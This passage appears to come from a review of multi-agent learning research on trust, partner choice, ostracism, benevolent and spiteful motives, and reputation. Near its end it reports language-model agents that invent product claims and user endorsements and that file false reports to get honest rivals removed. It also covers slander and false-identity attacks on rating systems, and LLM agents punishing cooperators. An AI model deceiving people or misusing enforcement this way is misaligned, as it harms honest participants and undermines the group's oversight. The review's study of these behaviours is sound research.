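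Nobandegani and colleagues tested this in the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. A trustor sends part of its money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the amount by K, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the trustee returns a fraction α of the multiplied amount with probability p and otherwise nothing, each unit sent brings back αpK on average. The trustor should send everything if αpK is more than 1 and nothing if it is less than 1. With K = 3 and p = 0.5, simulated trustors learned to send everything when α was 1 (an average return of 1.5 per unit) and nothing when α was 0.5 (0.75 per unit). But the trustees followed fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show why a trustee would return anything.

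### When the trustee is learning too

In Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, both players are Q-learners and take turns in the two roles. The trustor can invest 1 unit, which the game triples. The trustee can return half of the 3 units or keep them all. In a single game the trustee would keep everything, so the trustor would not invest. When the same two agents met again and again, however, they usually learned to trust and to reciprocate, provided that several conditions held:

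- They learned slowly, so that old experience still counted.
- They gave future rewards a high weight.
- They rarely explored once they had learned.
- The trustee's return at least covered the investment, which means a third of the money when the investment triples.
- The trustee kept enough for itself. Trust disappeared when it had to return more than about 80 per cent, and was high only when it had to return no more than about half.

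Trust declined at first because trustees found that betrayal was profitable and trustors stopped investing. After about 100 rounds, betrayal no longer earned anything, and trustees began to favour reciprocity. Trustors then started investing again, and each change reinforced the other. In the end, trustors invested after the trustee reciprocated, but withheld their money after a betrayal.

Simple arithmetic may explain the limit of one half, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a desire for fairness, although their agents have no such desire. If each betrayal leads to one missed investment, the trustee gains the share it should have returned and later loses the share it would have kept. When the two shares are equal, even a very patient trustee loses nothing by betraying.

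Their design also lets distrustful trustors find out, without sending any money, that a trustee has changed. The trustee chooses between reciprocity and betrayal even when it receives nothing, and the trustor sees that choice in the next round. In most real dealings, nobody can observe what a partner would have done with money it never received.

Future rewards also matter for trust between people. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) cites an experiment in which experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew how many rounds remained.

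### Trust in one's surroundings

Agents in a crowd may be unable to tell their partners apart. Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), a method that Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, published in March 2026, can work with a single trust value for an agent's surroundings as a whole. The value T lies between −1 and 1 and changes at each step by

ΔT = αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T)

Here s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or unfairness, and T̄ is a smoothed long-term value of T. The weights α, β and γ set how strongly each term counts. Suppose T is 0.6, T̄ is 0.4, and the agent has just had a bad outcome, with s = 0 and d = 1. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, trust falls from 0.6 to 0.38.

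When the agent's trust T is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, it mostly does what has worked before. Otherwise it explores more, so a distrustful agent keeps gathering evidence. Its exploration rate also rises when its trust fluctuates a lot. Agents also keep a short-term and a long-term memory of their actions and the rewards they received.

Chen and colleagues attached ETL to simple learners in three environments. In a grid where harvested squares need time to recover, agents with ETL clashed less often over resources than the same learners without it and left more unharvested at the end. Agents that harvest less will also leave more, so the leftovers alone don't prove better management.

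The Tower is a harder test. A platform with four units of food descends past four agents, one on each floor, and each can eat up to two units. If each takes one, everybody eats, but if each takes as much as it can, the top two eat everything. The agents change floors at random after each round, so four greedy agents still average one unit each, but some go hungry for several rounds in a row and starve. A single greedy agent among three that share would average 1.75 units, which gives each agent a strong incentive to take more than its share. Agents receive reward for what they eat and lose a point for starving.

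With ETL, the success rate stayed above 90 per cent, while ordinary Q-learning and another standard method never cooperated stably. But ETL's rate was high from the beginning, so this comparison is weak evidence about learning. In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues forced all the agents to be greedy for 200 episodes, which brought the success rate close to zero. Once the agents could choose for themselves, the rate took about 3,000 episodes to climb back above 90 per cent.

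The third environment was a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each 500 rounds long. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. ETL did well against more opponents than any other strategy, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Chen and colleagues report that ETL lost some early rounds to defectors and then cooperated less, but settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents. However, they counted a game as a success only if the average payoff exceeded 2.5. No strategy can average more than 1 against a constant defector, so the success rates don't measure how well ETL limits its losses against such an opponent.

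It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from trust. ETL also adds memory and adaptive exploration, and the designers decide which outcomes count as support or harm in each environment. In the Tower, for example, they can judge this by the food that remains, which gives an agent information about its neighbours' restraint that its reward does not contain.

### Whom to listen to

Agents that can identify their neighbours can trust some and ignore others. Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, using grids of up to 100 agents that had to agree on the correct value from two options, 1 and 0. Each reliable agent had a 70 to 100 per cent chance of starting with the correct value, depending on the experiment. Unreliable agents always sent 0. At every step, each reliable agent picked a value at random from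 its own and those of the neighbours it trusted, and could then start or stop trusting one neighbour.

The agents began each episode by trusting everyone and used Q-learning to decide whom to stop trusting. More of them ended up with the correct value than in groups that always trusted all their neighbours. But they were too suspicious, often ignoring reliable neighbours, and two reliable agents frequently failed to trust each other.

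The reward may be part of the problem. An agent gained a point if it and all its neighbours held the correct value, and otherwise lost one. As the formula is printed, an agent with an unreliable neighbour would always lose a point, whomever it trusted, so it could not learn from its rewards. Fung and colleagues compared their method only with trusting everyone and with knowing in advance who was reliable. They did not compare it with trusting nobody, in which case agents would keep their first value, which was usually correct. It is therefore hard to say how much their agents gained by choosing the right neighbours.

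### Choosing a partner, and leaving one

An agent that can choose its partners has more options than to trust or abstain. In Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents saw what everyone had done in their last game and chose whom to play next. The chosen agent could not refuse. Mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner nothing. Agents with random partners quickly learned to defect. Agents that could choose passed through several stages:

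1. They defected, since they had not yet learned to choose well.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they were picking cooperators more often, mainly to exploit them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents learned tit-for-tat, and exploitation became less profitable.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

So agents first used partner choice to exploit others, and it supported a norm only later. Cooperators survived the second stage because others kept choosing them, which gave them more games and more chances to meet another cooperator. As under image scoring, an agent that punished a defector damaged its own record, so fewer agents chose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this loss and earned the most, although they depended on others to punish defectors.

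Exploration mattered here too. Agents that explored too little never reached the cooperative stage, even in twice as many episodes. Those that explored more went through the stages faster but cooperated less at the end.

Agents can also learn when to leave a partner. In *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024), Q-learners that knew only their current partner's last action learned to leave after a defection, a rule called Out-for-Tat. By contrast, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) found in *Defection at First Sight* that agents that started with no information about one another learned to stay after the first meeting whatever happened, and to leave defectors only later.

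Leaving a defector helps only if the next partner is likely to be better. The same three researchers made this precise in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026). Each agent cooperates with a fixed probability, which it adjusts by learning. Cooperating always loses the agent c, and a cooperating partner is worth b. If agents play two rounds and stay together only after both cooperate, cooperating has an average advantage of

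b × variance − 2c

where the variance measures how much the agents' probabilities of cooperating differ. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, it has to exceed 0.067. If everyone cooperates half of the time, the variance is 0 and a new partner is no better than the old one. If half of the agents always cooperate and the rest never do, it is 0.25, and cooperating gains 0.55 points. In simulations, even identical agents could develop a group of cooperators if they learned fast enough, because chance made them more different from one another.

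Surprisingly, the opposite rule gives the same advantage. If only pairs of defectors stay together, a defector risks being stuck with another defector while all other pairs split up. Always staying and always leaving both end in defection. Zheng and colleagues' pairs also always stayed together, but their agents, unlike these, could react to what the partner had just done.

*Repeated games with partner choice* points out that freedom to leave also lets a defector escape before its partner retaliates. In its evolutionary simulations, the option to leave still raised cooperation substantially overall. Knowing who a partner is can hinder cooperation too, according to *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026). To avoid exploitation, a cooperator has to learn how to treat each partner separately, whereas a defector can profit as soon as it has learned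 to exploit one partner.

### Is ostracism enough?

Cooperation and ostracism usually develop together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) separated them by giving each of two agents one neural network to decide whether to cooperate and another to decide whether to stay connected. If either agent broke the connection, both got 0. If they stayed connected, each got 1 when both cooperated and 0 when both defected. When only one defected, it got 2 and its partner got −1. The researchers then fixed one part of one agent's behaviour and let the agents learn the rest.

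| Fixed behaviour of one agent | No chance to disconnect | Chance to disconnect at every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defection | Defection |
| Always cooperates | Cooperation collapsed | Cooperation dipped, then recovered |
| Tit-for-tat | Mostly cooperation | Cooperation, and sooner |
| Disconnects from defectors | Defection | Defection |

An agent that always cooperated could not withhold its help, so it learned to refuse connections more often after its partner defected. By the end, it tried to connect 63 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 40 per cent of the time after a defection. Cooperation almost disappeared when the researchers stopped both agents from learning when to connect, so being able to disconnect was not enough on its own.

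Ostracism alone failed because both agents soon learned to defect. Mutual defection gives a reward of 0, the same as having no connection, so a defector loses nothing when its partner leaves. Exclusion is a punishment only if the relationship has value, which here required somebody to be cooperating already.

The experiment also shows the trap of distrust. When agents could disconnect only every second step, cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner developed more slowly than when they could not disconnect at all. Ueshima and colleagues suggest that disconnected agents earn 0 whatever they choose, so they learn nothing about the benefits of cooperating.

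With only two agents, an agent that leaves its partner has no one else to play with. But in the partner-selection study, agents could replace a defector with a better partner, which probably helps explain why they learned to cooperate without any fixed cooperators.

### When agents don't know whether their interests align

So far, the agents have been unsure about their partners but not about the game. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that are unsure about the game itself. Two agents with 4 coins each decide whether to put them into a common pool, which is multiplied by f and split equally. An agent therefore gets back 2f coins from its own contribution of 4, so it gains by contributing when f is above 2. Between 1 and 2 the game is a social dilemma, and below 1 contributing reduces the total number of coins.

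Ten deep Q-learners trained on games with f between 0.5 and 3.5. In the uncertain condition, each agent saw f with a random error whose standard deviation was 2, which is large compared with the range. The average of f was also 2, so an agent that ignored its observation would have broken even by contributing.

Orzan and colleagues then added reputations, which followed stern judging except in games with f below 1, where they did not change. They also tested introspection, which gives an agent extra reward for doing well against a copy of itself. The table shows how often agents contributed.

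| Condition | f = 0.5 | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know f | 0% | 78% | 98% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 16% | 40% |
| Uncertain, with reputation | 22% | 33% | 65% |
| Uncertain, with introspection | 31% | 45% | 78% |
| Uncertain, with both | 30% | 49% | 83% |

Uncertainty was most clearly harmful at f = 3.5, where the agents had no conflict of interest but still contributed only 40 per cent of the time. The 78 per cent contribution rate at f = 1.5 is harder to interpret, because a selfish agent should not contribute in that game. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the learners may have carried over habits from the games where contributing pays. If so, the rate fell to 16 per cent partly because the agents stopped making a mistake that had helped the group.

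Orzan and colleagues found that reputation helped most where contributing was already in each agent's interest. It also raised contributions at f = 0.5, where contributing only wastes coins, but that increase was not significant. In their setup, whoever assigns the reputations knows the true value of f, but a real community might be as uncertain about it as its members are.

Fixed agents that followed the assessment rule raised contributions further, but also made the agents too willing to contribute in harmful games. When half of the population was fixed, agents with reputations contributed in 34 per cent of games at f = 0.5. Adding introspection cut this to 15 per cent, while contributions stayed at 71 per cent at f = 1.5 and 91 per cent at f = 3.5. These averages seem to include the fixed agents, so they don't show exactly how much the learners changed.

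## Do benevolent motives help good norms to form?

An agent that places enough weight w on its partner's reward will cooperate without needing a norm, trust in its partner, or concern for its own reputation. In the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5, any w above 0.2 is enough.

Researchers write this weight in different ways. Some use (1 − α) × own reward + α × other's reward, so w = α/(1 − α) and the threshold becomes α = 1/6. Others use social value orientation, an angle from social psychology. An agent with angle θ maximises cos θ × own reward + sin θ × others' average reward, so w = tan θ. At 0° the agent maximises only its own reward, at 45° it weights both equally, and at 90° it maximises only others' reward. The threshold in the donation game is about 11°.

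Kind agents still have to settle which of several good outcomes to aim for and who does the unpleasant work. Any selfish agents in the population can exploit them.

### One kind agent in a stag hunt

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied a game in which two hunters get 2 points each, a forager gets 1 whatever its partner does, and a lone hunter gets less than 1. If a lone hunter loses 2 points, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt. An agent with α = 0.5, which gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own, has a threshold of only 37.5 per cent because it also counts the harm of leaving its partner to hunt alone. If the other payoffs stay the same, α = 0.5 halves the threshold whatever a lone hunter gets. The threshold is then always below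 one half, which makes hunting risk-dominant for this agent.

In simulated pairs, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, because the selfish partner could learn that hunting was safe. The prosocial agent also earned more for itself, so even an owner who cared only about that agent's payoff might want to make it prosocial.

Prosocial agents had less influence in larger groups. When five agents formed a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly improved the odds of hunting, but in a fully connected group one prosocial agent had little effect. In another game, the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's benefit, and coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. An agent that raises its effort above the lowest helps nobody, so being prosocial gives it no reason to raise its effort before the others do.

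Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

### Who does the work?

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compared uniform populations of 30 agents with populations whose angles varied around an average. Groups of five played Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, and HarvestPatch, where a patch of apples dies once agents take its last apple. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

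| Population | HarvestPatch: group reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents at 45° did badly because the angle in this study was a target for how rewards should be divided, and agents lost reward for missing it. A group in which everyone collects one apple meets the 45° target as well as a group in which everyone collects a hundred.

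The pure altruists produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Most worked for others, while a few specialised in eating the apples. Someone has to accept the benefits, and identical altruists have no obvious way to decide who.

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations do better when equality is taken into account. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But the best mixed populations averaged 75°, and no uniform population was trained at that angle, so their success might come from their average rather than their variety. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared, mixing made little difference.

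A more recent study addresses both the division of labour and another weakness of this research: benevolent agents can usually see everyone else's rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn a model of its own rewards and use it to estimate how others were doing from what those others saw and did. In all three games tested, the best of these agents beat selfish learners on both total reward and a measure of welfare that accounts for fairness. The method works best when all agents like the same things, because each agent estimates how it would itself fare in another's place.

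The most productive versions often left one agent with almost nothing. In one game, some agents had to pull a lever at their own expense so that the others could leave a room, and the same agents always ended up doing it. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running estimate of everyone's past earnings and made further gains worth less to an agent that was already ahead. The agents then began to share the job. A convention of taking turns could also spread the work, but here the designers supplied both the record of earnings and the incentive to act on it.

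### Helping the worst-off

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off into agents called RAWL·E. An agent gains 0.4 points when its action improves the position of the worst-off member and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but didn't.

Four agents collect berries, eat them to stay alive, or throw them to one another. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees, and short agents can reach only those on the ground. In the other, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. The table shows averages for the allotments. Well-being is how long an agent could live on its health and the berries it carries.

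| Measure | Comparison agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in well-being (0 is equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

Inequality halved and total welfare did not fall, although the increase in berries eaten was not statistically significant. The comparison agents also got 0.5 points for throwing a berry, so they were not purely selfish. But RAWL·E agents got only 0.8 points for finding or eating a berry, while the others got 1, so keeping berries was less attractive to RAWL·E agents. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of caring about the worst-off.

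Woodgate and colleagues use the common 90 per cent threshold for a norm. One behaviour that reached it was throwing a berry when healthy, well supplied and near a neighbour in difficulty. By Axelrod's test this is not a norm, because agents penalise only themselves and never penalise others for keeping their berries. The researchers also didn't include any exploiters. An agent that never foraged would soon be the worst-off, so the others would have a reason to feed it.

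### Does variety in kindness teach reciprocity?

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested whether mixed motives lead to more varied behaviour than uniform selfishness. They trained four agents with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and four selfish agents. The selfish agents behaved much alike in each game, whereas the mixed group ranged from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating.

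The researchers then trained a selfish newcomer with each group. In a stag hunt, a newcomer trained with the mixed group learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but in a prisoner's dilemma it always defected.

The payoffs explain this. Cooperating there lost an agent 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and it gave the partner 3 or 4. Angles of 60° and 75° correspond to weights of about 1.7 and 3.7, at which cooperation is better against anyone. At 0° and −15°, defection always is. None of these agents had a reason to respond to what its partner did, so a selfish partner lost nothing by defecting. (A weight between 0.25 and 0.67 would be stranger still, since the agent would do best to help defectors and defect against cooperators.)

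### Kind agents among exploiters

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied how agents with different moral principles affect one another. There were nine types of agent: one selfish, four pro-social and four anti-social counterparts to the pro-social types. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each other type. Agents saw everyone's last move, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator loses 1 point and its partner gains 3.

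| Pro-social type | What it is rewarded for | Cooperation when this type was the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (consequentialist) | The two players' total payoff | About 70% |
| Kind (virtue-based) | Every act of cooperation | About 70% |
| Deontological (norm-based) | Loses reward for defecting on an agent that last cooperated | About 60% |
| Equality-seeking (virtue-based) | Equal payoffs | Below 60% |

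Eleven of the 16 agents in these populations, or 69 per cent, were pro-social, and selfish learners mostly defected, so the 70 per cent is not evidence that kindness spread. The selfish learners cooperated most, at close to 40 per cent, when the majority sought equality. This may be because an equality-seeking agent does best by matching its partner's move, so defecting against it can backfire.

The norm-based agents earned the least in the game. They almost always cooperated, but they preferred aggressive partners, who exploited them. These agents learned only from the rule against defecting on a cooperator, which an agent can never break if it plays only with defectors. They did not learn from their game payoffs, so being exploited did not change their behaviour.

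Partner choice therefore helped the exploiters here, although it eventually rewarded cooperators in the earlier experiment with purely selfish agents. Selfish agents have an incentive to choose cooperative partners, but agents with other motives may not. Tennant and colleagues let agents choose partners in every population, so their results don't show how the same agents would have fared with random partners.

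### Can kindness replace enforcement?

A selfish agent saves 1 point by refusing to help a known cheat. An agent that weights others' rewards by w = 0.3 loses 0.5 points of weighted reward by refusing, because helping anyone is worth 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 to it. Agents can therefore enforce a norm by refusing help, without losing much reward, only if they don't care much about the cheat.

Suppose that in a large population a share k helps everyone, a share d are discriminators, who help everyone except defectors, and reputations identify defectors perfectly. In the donation game, a defector earns 5k on average and a discriminator earns 4(k + d), so a selfish agent does better by discriminating only if d is greater than k/4. If 60 per cent of agents help everyone, defection is the better choice unless at least 15 per cent discriminate. Stern judging discourages indiscriminate help by giving a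 bad reputation to those who help bad agents, but a sufficiently benevolent agent may still help bad agents.

When fines enforce a norm, benevolence increases both the punisher's loss from fining a defector and its gain from preventing later defections. In Axelrod's norms game, a selfish punisher loses 2 points and has to prevent two defections to break even. If the punisher gives every other agent's reward a weight of 0.3, the defector's 9-point loss also counts, so punishing takes 4.7 points from the punisher's weighted reward. But preventing one defection adds 5.5 points, mostly because the bystanders keep points they would have lost. A benevolent agent that looks ahead therefore has more reason to punish than a selfish one. A learner might never discover this, because the larger loss is immediate and the benefit comes later.

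Some evidence suggests that more altruistic people punish less. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, argue that more altruism could reduce contributions to a public good by weakening the urge to punish free-riders. They cite an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. The effect is small, so altruism would reduce contributions only where those contributions depend heavily on the threat of punishment.

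Benevolence can replace enforcement when nearly everyone is benevolent enough. When a substantial minority is selfish, enough of the others must also be willing to punish or withhold help.

### Learning when to be kind

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) argues against training agents to be purely prosocial. Agents that meet only cooperators in training never experience defection, so nobody can be sure how they will respond to it.

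Baker instead changes the agents' motives in every training episode. The agents fall into random groups that share rewards in random proportions. Each agent gets a noisy reading of who shares with whom, and some readings are much noisier than others. An agent that can't tell whether its partner shares rewards with it has to judge by the partner's behaviour. In the tests, Baker removes both the sharing and the noise, so the agents play the original game for their own rewards.

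In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary selfish learners always defected. Agents trained with random preferences cooperated with one another, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents that shared rewards equally with their teammates never learned to reciprocate when they had no uncertainty about who those teammates were.

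Baker also tested for reputation in groups of three, where every agent could watch the others play. In one test, an agent watched a stranger's games and then played the stranger once. The agent usually defected if the stranger had always defected and cooperated if the stranger had always cooperated. The agents had no ratings or assessment rule, so they must have tracked others' conduct in their own memory.

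A harder test measured whether an agent would still favour a partner it had built a good relationship with after that partner had played a defector. The agent did so only imperfectly, and only if it had sometimes trained against earlier versions of the agents. Baker later found that reputation emerged much more reliably when the random preferences could also be hostile.

The same training also taught agents to form coalitions. In a simulated world with enough food for two of three agents, selfish learners each died about equally often. After training with uncertain preferences, the agents earned more and died less often overall, but a single agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode. The other two had learned to keep it away from the food.

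## How do malevolent agents damage norms and reputation, and what resists them?

An agent that harms others may be pursuing only its own reward. In the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5, a selfish agent defects because it saves 1 point, and it stops once defecting loses it more than 1 point. An agent that reports an innocent rival to get it banned is also selfish, but it does harm through the group's enforcement, so harsher enforcement makes it more dangerous. A spiteful agent accepts a loss in order to harm others, which can be represented by a negative weight w on their rewards.

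Selfish rule-breaking is by far the best studied of these among learning agents, because almost every experiment with a social dilemma includes defectors. Few researchers have studied the misuse of enforcement. Work on spite consists mostly of evolutionary models and conceptual arguments. (Agents can also do damage without any such motive, as when a fixed-strategy minority overturns a convention, a team copies an accepted cheat, or unreliable neighbours mislead a group that is trying to agree.)

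Spite is harder to deter than selfishness. With w = −0.5, defecting on a cooperator is worth 3.5 points of weighted reward, so the 2-point penalty that was enough for selfish agents would not stop a spiteful one. Spiteful agents can also benefit from punishing others. In Axelrod's norms game, a punisher loses 2 points and the target loses 9, so any agent with w below about −0.22 gains by punishing everybody, guilty or not. In Köster and colleagues' berry world, an agent that hits an innocent agent loses 20 points and the target loses 35, which moves the threshold to −0.57. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, an agent that punishes a cooperator loses 10 points and the cooperator loses only 3, so w would have to be below −3.3. Spiteful agents therefore gain less from punishment when the punisher loses more points relative to the target, but those losses also discourage agents from punishing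 real offenders.

### Where could spite come from?

An independent learner has no obvious way to learn spite, because it learns from its own reward and a spiteful act lowers that reward. This changes when an agent's success depends on how it compares with others. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steglitz in which an agent's payoff is its own points minus β times its partner's. They call β the degree of spite, and this payoff is equivalent to setting w = −β. At β = 1, only the agent's lead over its partner matters.

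*Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) simulates populations in which spite spreads by copying. Fifty agents repeatedly choose whom to visit, and reinforcement learning leads them back to partners that gave them good payoffs. In each meeting, a spiteful agent gives up c to take b from its partner, where b + c = 1. With b = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

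| | Other is social | Other is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Spiteful** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

An agent earns more by being social, whatever its partner does. But agents occasionally compare their average payoff per meeting with another agent's and copy the more successful behaviour. All agents learn to visit social agents. Spiteful agents therefore get few visitors, and most of their meetings are visits to social agents, which earn them 0.8 each. Social agents receive both social and spiteful visitors. A social agent with two social partners and one spiteful partner averages (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.73. This is less than its spiteful visitor's 0.8, so the social agent may copy the visitor and become spiteful.

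In a simplified version of the model, a single spiteful agent can convert the whole population if 3b − c is greater than 2, which means b must be more than three times c. In the full simulations, every population became either entirely social or entirely spiteful, and spite won under a wide range of conditions when b was large enough relative to c. Spite died out when agents compared total payoffs instead of averages, because social agents had many more meetings. It also failed to take over when agents' memories of past payoffs faded very slowly, because they were slow to abandon partners that had turned spiteful.

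These agents use reinforcement learning only to choose their partners. They copy spiteful behaviour, so the model doesn't show that an agent could learn it from its own rewards.

Rankings create a similar incentive. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in which every program plays every other and the organisers reward the highest-ranked. A program can then gain by harming an opponent at a small loss to itself, because the opponent may fall below it in the ranking. With two entrants, the contest is zero-sum, and the incentive usually weakens as more enter. Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups, with each program playing only against the other group and ranked only within its own. No program can then improve its rank by harming an opponent. But each program meets only about half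 as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable measure of its quality.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that selecting AI systems on relative performance could make harming others a goal in its own right. They add that training might also favour spite because a spiteful agent's threats are more credible, so opponents may give in to them. A system might also copy vengefulness from people, or generalise badly from punishments that were useful in training. For example, if agents learn to cooperate under a threat of extreme punishment, nobody triggers the punishment, so training never corrects its severity.

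Macé and colleagues propose remedies such as scoring agents on absolute performance, rewarding them for benefiting others and removing vengeful examples from the training data. They did not test these ideas, and they acknowledge that researchers first need a good way to tell spite from justified punishment. One possible test is to offer an agent the chance to secretly harm an innocent partner at a small loss to itself. If the agent accepted, neither deterrence nor material gain could explain its choice.

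### Punishing the cooperators

Antisocial punishment is the punishment of agents that cooperate, whether out of spite, in revenge, or by mistake. It reduces the incentive to cooperate. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), evolutionary models of a public goods game with optional participation produce cooperation about as often with antisocial punishment as with no punishment.

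Antisocial punishers also have a free-rider problem, because a defector does better by leaving others to punish cooperators. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) uses a model with players in overlapping groups of five on a grid to argue that this free-riding can make punishing defectors effective again.

Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that many studies rule out antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, by letting agents punish only defectors. They suggest that agents competing for partners might punish rivals to damage their reputations. In their own simulation, being punished did not change an agent's reputation, so agents had no such motive. The punishment of cooperators that persisted was therefore probably a mistake.

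Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports a more systematic pattern in small language models. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and could give up 1 to take 3 away from another member. This option raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered those of agents running Qwen 2.5 models by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size.

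In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors. Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, because agents punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in the next. But the choice of targets changed with the wording of the prompt, and Teo treats the pattern as a secondary result that needs replication. The experiment does not show why the models punished contributors, so it is weak evidence of spite.

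### False information about others

In a group that relies on ratings, an agent can do harm with false information alone. Four attacks on reputation systems are well known:

- **Slander:** an agent gives honest rivals bad ratings.
- **Inflated praise:** allies give one another better ratings than they deserve.
- **False identities:** one agent controls many accounts and rates others from all of them.
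- **Fresh starts:** an agent abandons a name with a bad record and returns as a newcomer.

Suppose an agent's reputation is the average of its ratings, which run from −1 to 1, and nine honest partners rate it 1. A single slanderer who rates it −1 lowers the average only to 0.8. If the slanderer also rates it −1 from ten false accounts, the average falls to −0.1. The same accounts could just as easily raise a cheat's reputation. A system can make this attack harder by requiring each account to deal with the target before rating it.

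An agent can gain by cheating and then changing its name if newcomers start with a good reputation. In the donation game, an agent that helps and receives help earns 4 points per meeting, while one that accepts help, gives none and then changes its name earns 5. Deducting more than 1 point for each new name would remove this advantage. Giving newcomers a bad reputation would also work, but honest newcomers would then have to help others before anybody helped them.

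Researchers know little about whether learning agents would discover these attacks, because simulations often exclude them. Dasgupta and Musolesi assume that reputations are complete and accurate. Wu and Silva assume that agents gossip truthfully. They leave to future work agents that spread false assessments of competitors or hide their own bad records.

### Reporting rivals for gain

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) directly tests whether language-model agents misuse enforcement. The agents compete in three environments and receive written norms for each.

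| Environment | What agents do | What they earn | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Post advertisements on a shared platform | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Answer the same request as a rival | 1 point for winning a vote among five simulated users | OpenAI's policies and terms |
| Fishery | Take up to 100 fish per round from a shared lake | The fish they catch | A United Nations code for fisheries |

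Half of the agents were bad and half were good. To make one kind of bad agent, the researchers fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on bad advice and insecure code. The matching good agents came from the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. The training data had nothing to do with these environments. Every simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds. Agents could report one another for breaking the norms. At first, any report immediately removed its target, which earned nothing from then on.

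The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms far more often than the good ones, for example by inventing product claims and user endorsements. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents also filed many false reports, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and enforcement worked much better. The experiment showed the same pattern with another model.

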